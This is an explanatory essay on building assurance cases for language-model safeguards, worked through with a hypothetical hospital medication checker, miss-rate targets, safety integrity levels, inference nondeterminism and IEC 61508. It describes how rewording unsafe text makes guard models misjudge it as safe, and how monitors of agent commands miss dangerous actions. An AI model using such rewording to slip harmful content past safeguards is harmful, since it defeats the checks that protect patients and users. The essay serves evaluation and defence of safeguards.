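# Assurance cases for safeguards that are language models

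## What a safeguard has to prove, and how an assurance case proves it

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Developers of aircraft and nuclear reactors have long written safety cases for their regulators, and AI researchers have begun writing them in the past few years.

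A safeguard is a component meant to stop another system's dangerous inputs, outputs or actions, such as a pressure relief valve or a language model that checks what another model writes. An engineer can work out from a valve's design when it will open. A language model learns its behaviour from training data, so nobody can tell from its design how likely it is to give the right answer. Hospitals, armed forces and banks ask for demonstrated safety before they accept a safeguard, and it is hard to say what would demonstrate the safety of a language model.

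### How a language model acts as a safeguard

The model takes in a text (a user's request, a draft answer, a command that an AI agent proposes to run) and produces a score or a verdict. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a common way to get the score. Their guard model answers with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Before it outputs either, it has computed a raw number *z* for each, and the software turns the two numbers into a probability:

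$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The software blocks the text if the probability of "unsafe" reaches a threshold. Suppose the model's raw number for "safe" is half a point higher than its raw number for "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe" is then 0.38, so the software passes the text at a threshold of 0.5 but blocks it at 0.3. Some guard models write out a verdict instead and give no usable score, so the operator can change how readily they block text only by changing the instructions or choosing between a strict and a loose setting.

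A demand is an occasion on which the safeguard should act. A miss is a demand on which it fails to act, and the miss probability is the chance that it misses a demand drawn at random from real use. A false alarm is a harmless case that it blocks. Lowering the threshold makes the safeguard block more cases, so misses fall and false alarms rise. A safeguard that blocks every case never misses, so a miss probability means little without the false-alarm rate.

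Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangerous actions. Claude Code is a programming agent, and a separate model decides whether its riskier commands may run. A quick first check, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 actions sampled from ordinary use and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. Anthropic then added a slower check that reasons about whatever the quick one flags. False alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The slower check can only release actions that the quick one would have blocked, so adding it could hardly have raised false alarms or reduced misses.

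Guard models differ widely in how they trade missed harmful text against false alarms. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them in *TRACE*. Google's ShieldGemma models blocked harmless text far more often than they missed harmful text, while Meta's LlamaGuard-4 did the reverse. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on users' prompts, with 9.58% misses and 9.11% false alarms. Most of the answers used for scoring came from a majority vote of three other language models, so some of these errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

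Developers commonly leave the threshold at 0.5 without much thought. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) reports that two purpose-built guard models got their highest F1 scores at about 0.1. F1 is a standard measure that averages the share of harmful cases caught and the share of blocks that were right. A hospital has no particular reason to maximize that average. It may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, and it has to choose its threshold accordingly.

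### The medication checker

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI assistant drafts 1,000 medication orders a day. Five of them are dangerous, such as a tenfold dose or a drug the patient is allergic to. A second language model, the checker, reads each draft alongside the patient's record and must block the dangerous ones. Each dangerous order is a demand on the checker, so it faces 1,825 demands a year. If the hospital can tolerate one missed dangerous order a year, the checker's miss probability can be at most 1 in 1,825, or about 0.055%.

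The target is an average. If misses are independent, a checker that exactly meets it will leak no dangerous orders in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. Whether the checker meets the target also depends on the number of demands, because the average number of leaks is the miss probability multiplied by the number of demands. If an update to the drafting assistant raises the number of dangerous orders from five a day to ten, the average number of leaks doubles even though the checker hasn't changed.

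The error rates above come from other tasks, so they give only a rough sense of scale. A miss rate of 9.58% would let through about 175 dangerous orders a year, and a rate of 17% would let through about 310.

The closest real counterpart did much better. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an openly available OpenAI model on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. An expert clinician judged that 206 of them had a medication problem that called for action, and the model had flagged all 206. However, the clinician saw the model's output while judging, which probably increased their agreement. When the researchers ran the model again on the same records, it repeated only 96.4% of its flags. In the invented hospital, a checker that missed 3.6% of the orders it should stop would let through about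 66 of them a year.

The same false-alarm rate has very different effects in the two settings. The model flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem, or 16.9%. Three quarters of the patients in the sample did have one, so 94.5% of all flags were still right. The hospital's checker handles 995 harmless orders a day. At the same rate, it would block 168 of them alongside the 5 dangerous ones, so only about 3% of blocks would be right. The pharmacists who clear the queue would soon learn to expect a false alarm and might release dangerous orders too, which would defeat the safeguard even if its miss probability stayed the same.

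Showing that the checker beats the people who now do the checking, as a supplier might propose, is separate from showing that it leaks at most one order a year. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the first kind of claim for programming. Researchers slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time; the model blocked 89% of the same commands. A checker with the same 11% miss rate would still leak about 200 orders a year. The comparison would also have to be repeated in the hospital, since a pharmacist checking doses may be far more attentive than a tester clicking through prompts.

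### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in other industries already have a scale for targets like the hospital's. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level combines a target failure rate with required development methods. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that the way to count failures depends on how often the safety function has to act. If demands come no more than once a year, as with a household smoke alarm, the target is a probability of failure per demand. If they come more often, the target is a number of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table below converts the hourly limit for a checker that receives five demands a day.

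| Level | Rare demands: failures per demand | Frequent demands: dangerous failures per hour | Miss probability the checker must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 4.8 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 4.8 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 4.8 in 10 million |
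| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 4.8 in 100 million |

The checker faces 1,825 demands a year, so it belongs in the column for frequent demands. In that column, the dangerous failure rate equals the rate at which hazards get through, according to *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a note from the industrial controls maker Omron. Five demands a day is about 0.208 an hour, so leaked orders per hour equal 0.208 times the miss probability. To keep leaks below SIL 1's upper limit of 0.00001 an hour, the miss probability must be below 0.00001 ÷ 0.208, or about 4.8 in 100,000. At that limit, the hospital would see about one leak every eleven years. Its own target of one a year allows about eleven times as many leaks, so it doesn't meet even SIL 1.

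It is easy to use the column for rare demands by mistake, which favours the supplier. That column puts a miss probability of 1 in 1,825 in the SIL 3 band, but a safeguard that meets five demands a day has to be far more reliable on each one to produce the same number of accidents as one that meets a single demand a year. The two columns agree only at about one demand a year, where a SIL 1 function that fails on one demand in ten fails once in ten years, close to the hourly column's limit of one failure in eleven years. The bands are only a yardstick here, because whether IEC 61508 admits a learned component at all is a separate question.

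### Claim, argument, evidence, context

ISO (2022), the international standards body, defines an assurance case in its standard 15026-2 as an auditable document that argues convincingly and soundly for a claim, from tangible evidence, in a given context. The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out false. Context fixes what the words of the claim mean and what its authors assume. Evidence is the body of records and results, and each item should carry a note of where it applies and how uncertain it is. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the checker, a fragment might run:

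- Claim: the checker lets through, on average, no more than one dangerous order a year.
- Context: this hospital's adult wards, 1,000 AI-drafted orders a day of which about 5 are dangerous, and a written definition of "dangerous" from the chief pharmacist.
- Argument: at 1,825 demands a year, the claim holds if the miss probability is at most 1 in 1,825 and no blocked order reaches a patient without a pharmacist's review.
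- Evidence on misses: the checker's results on dangerous orders from this hospital, which pharmacists labelled without seeing its verdicts.
- Evidence on blocking: test records showing that the ordering software holds every blocked order until a pharmacist signs.

Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to see where it could fail. ISO notes that the step from evidence to claim may be invalid, the context may not fit, or the evidence may be irrelevant or untrustworthy. In the fragment, the evidence on misses is relevant to the claim only if the test orders resemble those the assistant will draft next month and the checker tested is the same one running on the wards. Engineers call a model frozen when its weights, prompt, threshold and serving software are fixed and recorded. If a hospital adjusts the threshold even slightly to reduce false alarms, it is using a different checker for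 the purposes of the argument.

Each such condition becomes a separate claim, supported by its own evidence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full tree of such claims for a hypothetical AI assistant whose safeguards must keep novices from getting help with large-scale harm. The top claim is that the risk stays below a set threshold. It rests partly on three other claims: the test requests represent real ones, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and the safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is in use. All three apply to the hospital almost word for word.

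The ISO standard sets requirements for the form of an assurance case but not for the quality of its contents, so a case can conform fully and still contain a weak argument. Owners are expected to revise the case whenever the system, its surroundings or its use changes. A separate literature covers methods for building a complete argument and for attacking it.

### What people mean by "guarantee"

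If a hospital board asks whether the checker is guaranteed to work, people may confidently say yes but mean quite different things.

A mathematical guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every possible input. Such a proof is possible for parts of the hospital's system. For example, a programmer could prove that the ordering software never releases an order unless the checker has returned "pass" or a pharmacist has signed. Nobody can yet prove that the checker blocks every dangerous order. The first obstacle is that no one has a formal definition of a dangerous order that covers every drug, patient and phrasing. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) relied mostly on empirical approaches to AI safety in general in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, because they judged that approaches with theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time.

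In statistics, a guarantee is a bound on a failure rate with a stated confidence, such as 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 1 in 1,825 for orders like those in the test. The 95% means that the method would give a false bound in at most 5% of repeated trials. It does not guarantee that any single order will be caught. In the English study, the model flagged all 206 problems, and Normand and colleagues gave a 95% interval for the detection rate of 98.2% to 100%. At the lower end, the model would miss 1.8% of problems, or about 33 leaked orders a year in the hospital. A stronger model would not narrow that interval, because this one already had a perfect score. Only more test cases would, and the hospital's target requires thousands.

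A safety engineer may instead mean evidence that the developers followed a prescribed process. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an international technical report, explains why. Functional safety first dealt with random hardware failures. As software took over safety functions, the focus moved to systematic failures, which come from a flaw in specification, design or training and recur whenever the triggering conditions do. A test exposes such a flaw only if it happens to create those conditions, so the standards also prescribe how people specify, design and review the product. Records of that work are evidence that serious flaws are less likely, but they do not give a miss probability. They are also less suited to a language model, because its behaviour depends more on data than on a written specification. A SIL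 requires the prescribed process as well as the numerical limit, so a checker that had met the limit of 4.8 in 100,000 in testing could still fail to reach SIL 1 because it lacked the development record.

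## Random output, unpredictable behaviour and software failure

A safety engineer may reject the hospital's checker before looking at any test results. Language models are stochastic, the objection runs, meaning that chance plays a part in their output, so nobody can certify one. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The checker can give different verdicts on the same order.
2. If its verdicts vary, nobody can predict how it will behave.
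3. Proper safety software always does the same thing with the same input, so it has no failure probability.
4. An assessor can certify a component only if its developers can show in advance how it will behave.

In 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a draft rule for drug manufacturing that relies on similar reasoning. PIC/S's *Annex 22* allows AI models that, "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs". It excludes other models, explicitly including language models, from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

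People who call a model stochastic may have any of four properties in mind:

| Property | What it looks like in the hospital | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness | The software draws the verdict by lot from the model's probabilities | Switch sampling off |
| Numerical variation in serving | An order's score shifts slightly when the server is busier or uses another chip | Fix the order of arithmetic, the hardware and the software |
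| Sensitivity to small changes of input | The checker blocks an order but passes the same order in other words | Train the model to be more consistent, which helps only partly |
| Behaviour that nobody can predict from the design | Pharmacists find out whether the checker catches a given error only by trying it | Test it on many cases |

Only sampling and numerical variation make the checker give different verdicts on an identical order.

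### Switching off sampling

A language model that writes text has a raw number *z* for every possible next word, not only for "safe" and "unsafe". The software usually draws a word at random from the resulting probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much chance matters:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the word with the highest number approaches 1. When *T* is set to 0, the software picks that word without a random draw, which engineers call greedy decoding. Software that compares a guard model's probability of "unsafe" with a threshold doesn't need a random draw either.

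Switching off sampling makes the checker's verdict repeatable, but not necessarily correct. Suppose the checker gives a dangerous order a probability of 0.38 for "unsafe" and 0.62 for "safe". With sampling at a temperature of 1, it blocks the order on 38% of runs. At a temperature of 0, it outputs "safe" every time, so the order always gets through.

### Why identical requests can still get different answers

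Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same request, although in theory it should give the same one every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

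The differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a program that starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts before adding.

Thinking Machines Lab found that this variation comes mainly from batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics chip (GPU) splits up its sums. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this hardly matters when a language model is answering requests. *DiFR* (2025) explains a further source of variation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks.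 The choice of sub-network can depend on the other requests in the batch.

The laboratory rewrote the small GPU programs, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

Rounding can change an answer only where two candidate words are almost tied. If a checker gives a one-word verdict, rounding can therefore change it only on orders that score very close to the threshold. If the checker writes out its reasoning first, rounding at any near-tie can change the reasoning that follows, and so the verdict. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy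 of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. For the two models that didn't reason at length, it was less than 2 points. The set has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a larger set, the same reasoning model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation.

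*LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch-invariant inference. This can slow a shared server. In one test, a single request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) takes another approach, padding every batch to the same size while the model generates text.

These methods assume that the hardware stays the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips for the layers that do most of the arithmetic. In tests that ran over two days, up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to give different answers on different chips only because one model's standard prompt included the current date. The checker's prompt may need the date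 too, perhaps to work out a patient's age, so a replay has to use the recorded date.

A hospital that runs its own checker can prevent varying verdicts more easily than a large provider can. At 1,000 orders a day, it can process each order alone, which keeps the batch size at one. It also has to control the rest of the serving system, because scheduling and stored calculations can change the results too (*Vosti*, 2026). If the hospital buys the checker as an online service, it depends on the supplier for all of this. In both cases, varying verdicts result from how the operator runs the model, and the operator can largely prevent them.

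### How a repeatable checker misses a reworded order

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and a daily dose can kill them. Suppose the AI assistant drafts "methotrexate 10 mg once daily", and the checker gives it a 0.97 probability of being unsafe and blocks it. The next week the assistant drafts "methotrexate 10 mg with breakfast" for a similar patient, and the checker gives that a probability of 0.22 and lets it through. Engineers could replay the second order a thousand times and get exactly the same probability each time.

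Real guard models can change their verdict when an answer is reworded. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model reword answers without changing their meaning and gave the versions to six guard models. When a guard model had confidently rated the original unsafe, at least one rewording was rated safe in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. When it had confidently rated the original safe, a rewording changed the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. The figures for unsafe answers are rough. Several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests few examples, and a small language model judged whether each rewording kept its meaning. Still, changes from unsafe to safe, which would let harmful text through, were far more common than the reverse.

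The two researchers then trained the guard models to score all versions of an answer alike, and the average flip rate fell by between 45% and 81%. A simpler version of the training, which pulled each score towards the average for its group, often produced the fewest flips. It did so partly by pushing scores towards "safe", since a model that rates every answer safe never flips, and accuracy on a standard test fell.

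The second premise, that varying verdicts make behaviour unpredictable, therefore rests on a confusion between random output and unpredictable behaviour. A casino can predict its yearly roulette takings quite well even though every spin is random. The methotrexate checker always gives the same verdict on the same input, but no one could have predicted from its design that "with breakfast" would get through.

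### Random and systematic failure

Random failures come from wear. A relief valve's spring corrodes, for example, and two valves from the same batch stick at different times. Engineers can measure how often this happens across many valves, and they can fix a stuck valve by replacing it with an identical one. An identical replacement doesn't fix a systematic failure. If the designer specified too small an opening, every valve of that type will fail under the same pressure. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) treats design flaws in hardware together with software errors for this reason.

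The checker's misses are systematic, even with sampling switched on. Chance may decide whether a particular run catches a particular order, but the model's weights set the probability, which doesn't get worse with age. Installing a fresh copy of the model doesn't change that probability, and taking a vote across several runs won't catch an order that the checker always misses.

Existing safety standards set probability targets for a complete safety function but not for the software inside it, according to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022). The usual reason is that software fails systematically. This is the best support for the third premise, that a failure probability makes no sense for proper software. Kläs and colleagues disagree with that premise because some faults always remain in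 practice, and engineers can estimate how likely real use is to trigger them.

### Why fixed code has a failure probability

A program's response to each input may be fixed, but nobody knows exactly which inputs it will meet or which of them trigger a fault. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out the standard calculation for ordinary software. It extends easily to a checker whose verdicts vary. Let *x* be a dangerous order, let *p(x)* be the chance that the checker misses that order, and let *P(x)* be the share of dangerous orders in real use that are like *x*. These shares make up the operational profile. The miss probability is the average:

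$$q = \sum_x P(x)\,p(x)$$

For a fully repeatable checker, *p(x)* is either 0 or 1 for every order, but with sampling it can be anywhere in between. In both cases, *q* is an ordinary probability that engineers can estimate from tests.

The formula can also be used to calculate how repeatability affects the miss probability. Suppose two hospitals, each with 1,825 dangerous orders a year, use the same checker, which answers "safe" or "unsafe". For 97% of these orders, it always answers "unsafe". The other 3% are harder, and the probability that it answers "unsafe" is 0.6 for some of them and 0.3 for the rest.

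| Hospital | Orders scored 0.6 | Orders scored 0.3 | Misses a year with sampling | Misses a year without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 27.4 | 18.3 |
| B | 1% | 2% | 32.9 | 36.5 |

With sampling, hospital A's miss probability is 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.015. Without sampling, the checker catches every order scored 0.6 and misses every order scored 0.3, so the miss probability is 0.01. Hospital B has more orders that the checker tends to get wrong, so switching sampling off makes its results slightly worse. The two hospitals get very different results from identical software, so a miss probability always applies to a checker and an operational profile together.

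In ordinary software, too, the number of faults is a poor guide to how often a program fails. Zhao recounts a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. A hundred such faults would together cause one failure every 50 years, whereas a single more active fault could cause one every five years.

### What repeatability is good for

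Repeatability helps most after an incident. If a dangerous order gets through, the hospital can replay it, get the same verdict and change one detail at a time until the verdict flips. Auditors can also confirm that the logged verdict came from the approved checker.

Repeatable output also makes regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change) much more informative. The model in the English medication study repeated only 96.4% of its flags on a second run. At that rate, about 36 of 1,000 flags would disappear on a rerun even with no change to the system, which could easily hide an update that makes the model miss ten.

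These are good reasons to ask for repeatable output, but they don't justify making it the test for admission. A checker with batch-invariant serving could meet the draft annex's requirement for identical outputs and still miss every methotrexate order that mentions breakfast. The European Medicines Agency has been reassessing the exclusion of language models and scheduled an expert workshop on the annex for summer 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. In August, PharmTech (2026) still described the annex as a draft.

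### The missing specification

The fourth premise, that developers must show in advance how a component will behave, still holds. This requirement would be just as much of a problem for a checker with no randomness.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) splits a program's failure probability into two factors, the chance that it contains a relevant fault and the chance that it fails on a random demand if it does. Suppose reviewers of a short allergy-checking program are 90% sure that it has no fault, and think a faulty version would fail on one demand in 100. The overall failure probability is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. Careful design and review have reduced it tenfold before anyone runs a test. Nobody can credibly claim even a 10% chance that a language model is free of faults, so nearly all the evidence has to come from how often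 it fails.

Reviewers can reach that kind of confidence in ordinary software because they can check it against a specification. If the specification requires the program to block penicillins for patients with a recorded penicillin allergy, a programmer writes code that compares the drug's ingredients with the allergy list. A reviewer can read that code, and a tester can try every penicillin the hospital stocks. Engineers call this link from requirement to behaviour traceability.

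According to the technical report published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification for a learned checker, so there are no individual requirements to trace. The developers can add examples of penicillin allergies to the training data, but they can't find the part of the model that now handles these allergies. The checker may have learned the rule, or it may only react to a few common brand names. The new examples may also have weakened its handling of overdoses, so the developers have to retest that too.

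## What safety standards allow a learned component to do

Safety standards for software assume that developers work from written requirements, which a learned checker lacks. The best-known entry on AI in one such standard, IEC 61508, covers only a particular use of AI and isn't a ban. The requirements that are hardest for a language model to meet are elsewhere in the standard and apply to all software. Many people nonetheless conclude that the standards forbid AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), for example, describes IEC 61508 as practically forbidding it in many critical infrastructures.

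### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists development techniques in tables and rates each one at each safety integrity level (SIL). The table for software architecture has a row called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition has no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at every higher level. The final draft of the first edition had the same ratings (IEC, 1997).

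Part 7 describes what each row covers. Its first edition (IEC, 2000) describes software that forecasts faults in a running system, corrects them, and supports maintenance and "supervisory actions". The AI works from rules that developers can derive from the specification and check against it. The suggested reading dates from the 1980s, when AI of this kind usually meant an expert system, a program that applies rules written by people. A note also refers readers to a warning that safety systems should normally discard faulty data rather than repair it, because error-correcting codes can properly repair only some errors.

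The warning suggests a distinction between blocking a faulty medication order and correcting it. If the medication checker finds a tenfold overdose and blocks the order, it discards faulty data. If it instead divides the dose by ten and sends the order on, it corrects the data, which the entry discourages. Blocking an order by mistake delays a pharmacist, but changing a dose by mistake puts a new error into an order that now looks checked.

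A checker that only blocks is closer to a technique in another row of the same table, which the first edition calls a "safety bag". This is an external monitor, on a separate computer and with a different specification, that only has to keep the main computer's actions safe, even if they are incorrect. The 1997 draft recommends safety bags from SIL 2 upwards, and IEC suggests a conference paper called "Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety" as reading. However, the safety bag's own hardware and software should meet the appropriate SIL, so the row supports including a checker in the design but doesn't reduce the evidence the checker needs.

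An assessor could still apply the AI entry to the checker, because blocking an order is arguably a supervisory action. A supplier would therefore be unwise to base its case on the row's title alone.

### What "not recommended" obliges a developer to do

Developers may use a technique that the standard marks "not recommended", or leave out one that it marks "highly recommended", but the 1997 draft requires them to set out their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

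The assessor must be independent, and more so at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces the scale of required independence. At SIL 1, one person who took no part in the work is enough. SIL 4 requires a separate organization, although a department of a large company may be separate enough to count as one.

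The hospital's target of one leaked order a year is looser than SIL 1, so the hospital has nothing to justify under the AI entry. It would need to justify using AI only at SIL 2, where the checker would have to miss fewer than 4.8 dangerous orders in a million.

Some standards for particular industries are stricter. Kenexis' *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming* quotes a requirement from IEC 61511, the standard for chemical plants and similar sites. Engineers who use certain general-purpose controllers for safety must configure them so that "the system does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". This ban covers only that one kind of controller.

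### Requirements that apply to all software

Lundteigen, in the university course text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, interprets the 2010 edition of the standard as not permitting AI at all, because developers can hardly show that a learned system has the general properties expected of safety software, such as a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. This interpretation is too strong, since developers may justify departures from the standard's tables, but an assessor may well refuse to accept AI at SIL 3.

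ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished in 2024, goes through the standard's tables and asks which techniques still work for AI. The answer often differs between the ordinary code that runs a model and the trained model itself:

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Code that runs the model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards, structured programming | Works | Very difficult |
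| Tracing safety requirements to software | Works | Sometimes difficult, because nobody can list every case |
| Formal proof | Works for portions | Hardly possible for the whole |
| Probabilistic testing | Works | Works |
| Impact analysis and retesting after changes | Works | Works, if developers plan for changes in advance |

Testing and change control can be applied to the model, but most methods that depend on reading the program can't. The 1997 draft highly recommends coding standards and structured programming even at SIL 1, and adds static analysis (examining code without running it) at SIL 2. The checker's developers would have to justify each omitted method to the assessor, with more omissions to justify at higher SILs.

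The 1997 draft of the standard recommends probabilistic testing, a form of statistical evidence, at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. However, this testing supplements a reviewed design.

The IET, a British engineering institution, accepts in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that developers can't show that AI complies with conventional good practice, and proposes that they use alternative safety arguments to make up for this. British regulators normally look for conformity with recognized standards, but where none exists, a developer can argue from first principles. The IET advises caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large.

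### Buying the model from a supplier

A hospital is unlikely to train its own language model. Under IEC 61508, a bought-in model is a pre-existing software element, and The 61508 Association lists three routes for admitting one:

- The supplier developed it in conformance with IEC 61508 from the start.
- It has proved itself in use.
- An assessor examines a development process that did not conform and finds it good enough.

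The table above lists the obstacles to the first route. Proof in use looks more promising because a popular model handles an enormous number of requests, but the supplier must have configuration records for the whole period, an auditable count of the copies in use and a fault database that allows for under-reporting. It must also give a quantitative justification for pooling results from different versions. Under-reporting is a serious problem for a checker, because a missed order enters the records only if someone notices it.

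The first edition of the IEC standard was even stricter. It required at least a year of service, an unchanged specification and no safety-related failures. Even a checker that exactly met the hospital's target would break the last condition in most years. The criterion suits software that either contains a relevant fault or doesn't, so it is a poor fit for a component that everyone expects to fail occasionally.

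The third route is probably the most realistic, but it depends on the supplier opening its development process to an assessor. Many suppliers of language models keep their training data and methods confidential.

All three routes require a safety manual. It must identify the exact version and configuration, list outstanding problems, state the assumptions behind safe use, and define the element's safe state and how it handles faults. For the checker, the safe state would be to hold the order for a pharmacist, including when the model times out or returns a garbled verdict. Every claim in the manual also needs supporting evidence. According to the guide, a safety-related system can't use an element without supporting evidence.

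If a program performs both safety and non-safety functions, developers must treat all of it as safety-related unless they can show that the functions are adequately independent. If the hospital used a single model with one prompt for drafting orders and another for checking them, it would have to either show that drafting can't interfere with checking or apply the safety requirements to the drafting assistant as well.

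### The railway standard

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, has a row in its architecture table for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The row covers a learned safeguard because its title isn't limited to fault correction. The standard makes no recommendation for or against these techniques at basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1, but it is more restrictive for safety functions at SIL 1 and above.

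In April 2026 the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment for comment until 26 June. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* gives April 2027 as the planned publication date. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements. The drafters considered standards for AI in safety-critical uses too immature to justify looser rules.

The draft mentions large language models as tools that can write code, test cases and documentation. Its architecture table applies to software that performs a function while the railway is running, and not directly to such tools. If the same distinction were applied to the hospital, the table would cover a language model that checks live orders, while the rules for support tools would cover one that helps programmers write tests for a conventional dose checker. Those rules include a new recommendation to record the versions of any models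 and data that a tool relies on.

The drafters list four hard problems for learned software that performs a safety function, none of them specific to trains. They call a problem hard if nobody can yet be confident of solving it with techniques that exist or are being developed. Developers have to ensure that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verify software whose structure they can't analyse, check that it has learned the right function, and deal with both inputs designed to mislead the model and the model's lack of causal understanding.

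### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 replaces a single rating for AI with two questions: what job the AI does, and how well developers can show that it has the properties the job needs. As a technical report it offers guidance, and it presents its classification as an example. The answer to the first question is a usage level:

| Level | Role of the AI | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
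| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A checker releases or blocks orders |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for signs that the dose-limit software has failed |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model helps write the dose-limit software |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automatic decisions | A model helps write a display of reference doses |
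| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model screens drafts before a complete set of other checks |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A model on an isolated computer summarizes prescribing trends |

The answer to the second question is a technology class. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand. Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers AI for which developers cannot identify such requirements and methods.

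The report combines the two scales as follows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Add an appropriate set of requirements | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts | Apply existing risk-reduction concepts |

The notes to this table allow AI at levels A1 to C to learn only offline, during development, and allow learning during operation only at level D. Elsewhere the report is slightly less strict, advising very careful consideration before systems that learn during operation are used at the higher levels, because they can move away from the behaviour their developers tested. The report also connects learning during operation with "dynamic reconfiguration", another technique that the 1997 draft of IEC 61508-3 marks as not recommended from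 SIL 2 upwards.

A frozen checker meets this condition, but one that retrains every night on the pharmacists' decisions doesn't. The table doesn't cover a checker with fixed weights that stores past corrections and adds them to its prompt. Since those corrections change how the checker handles future orders, the hospital should treat it as learning in operation.

### Where the medication checker fits

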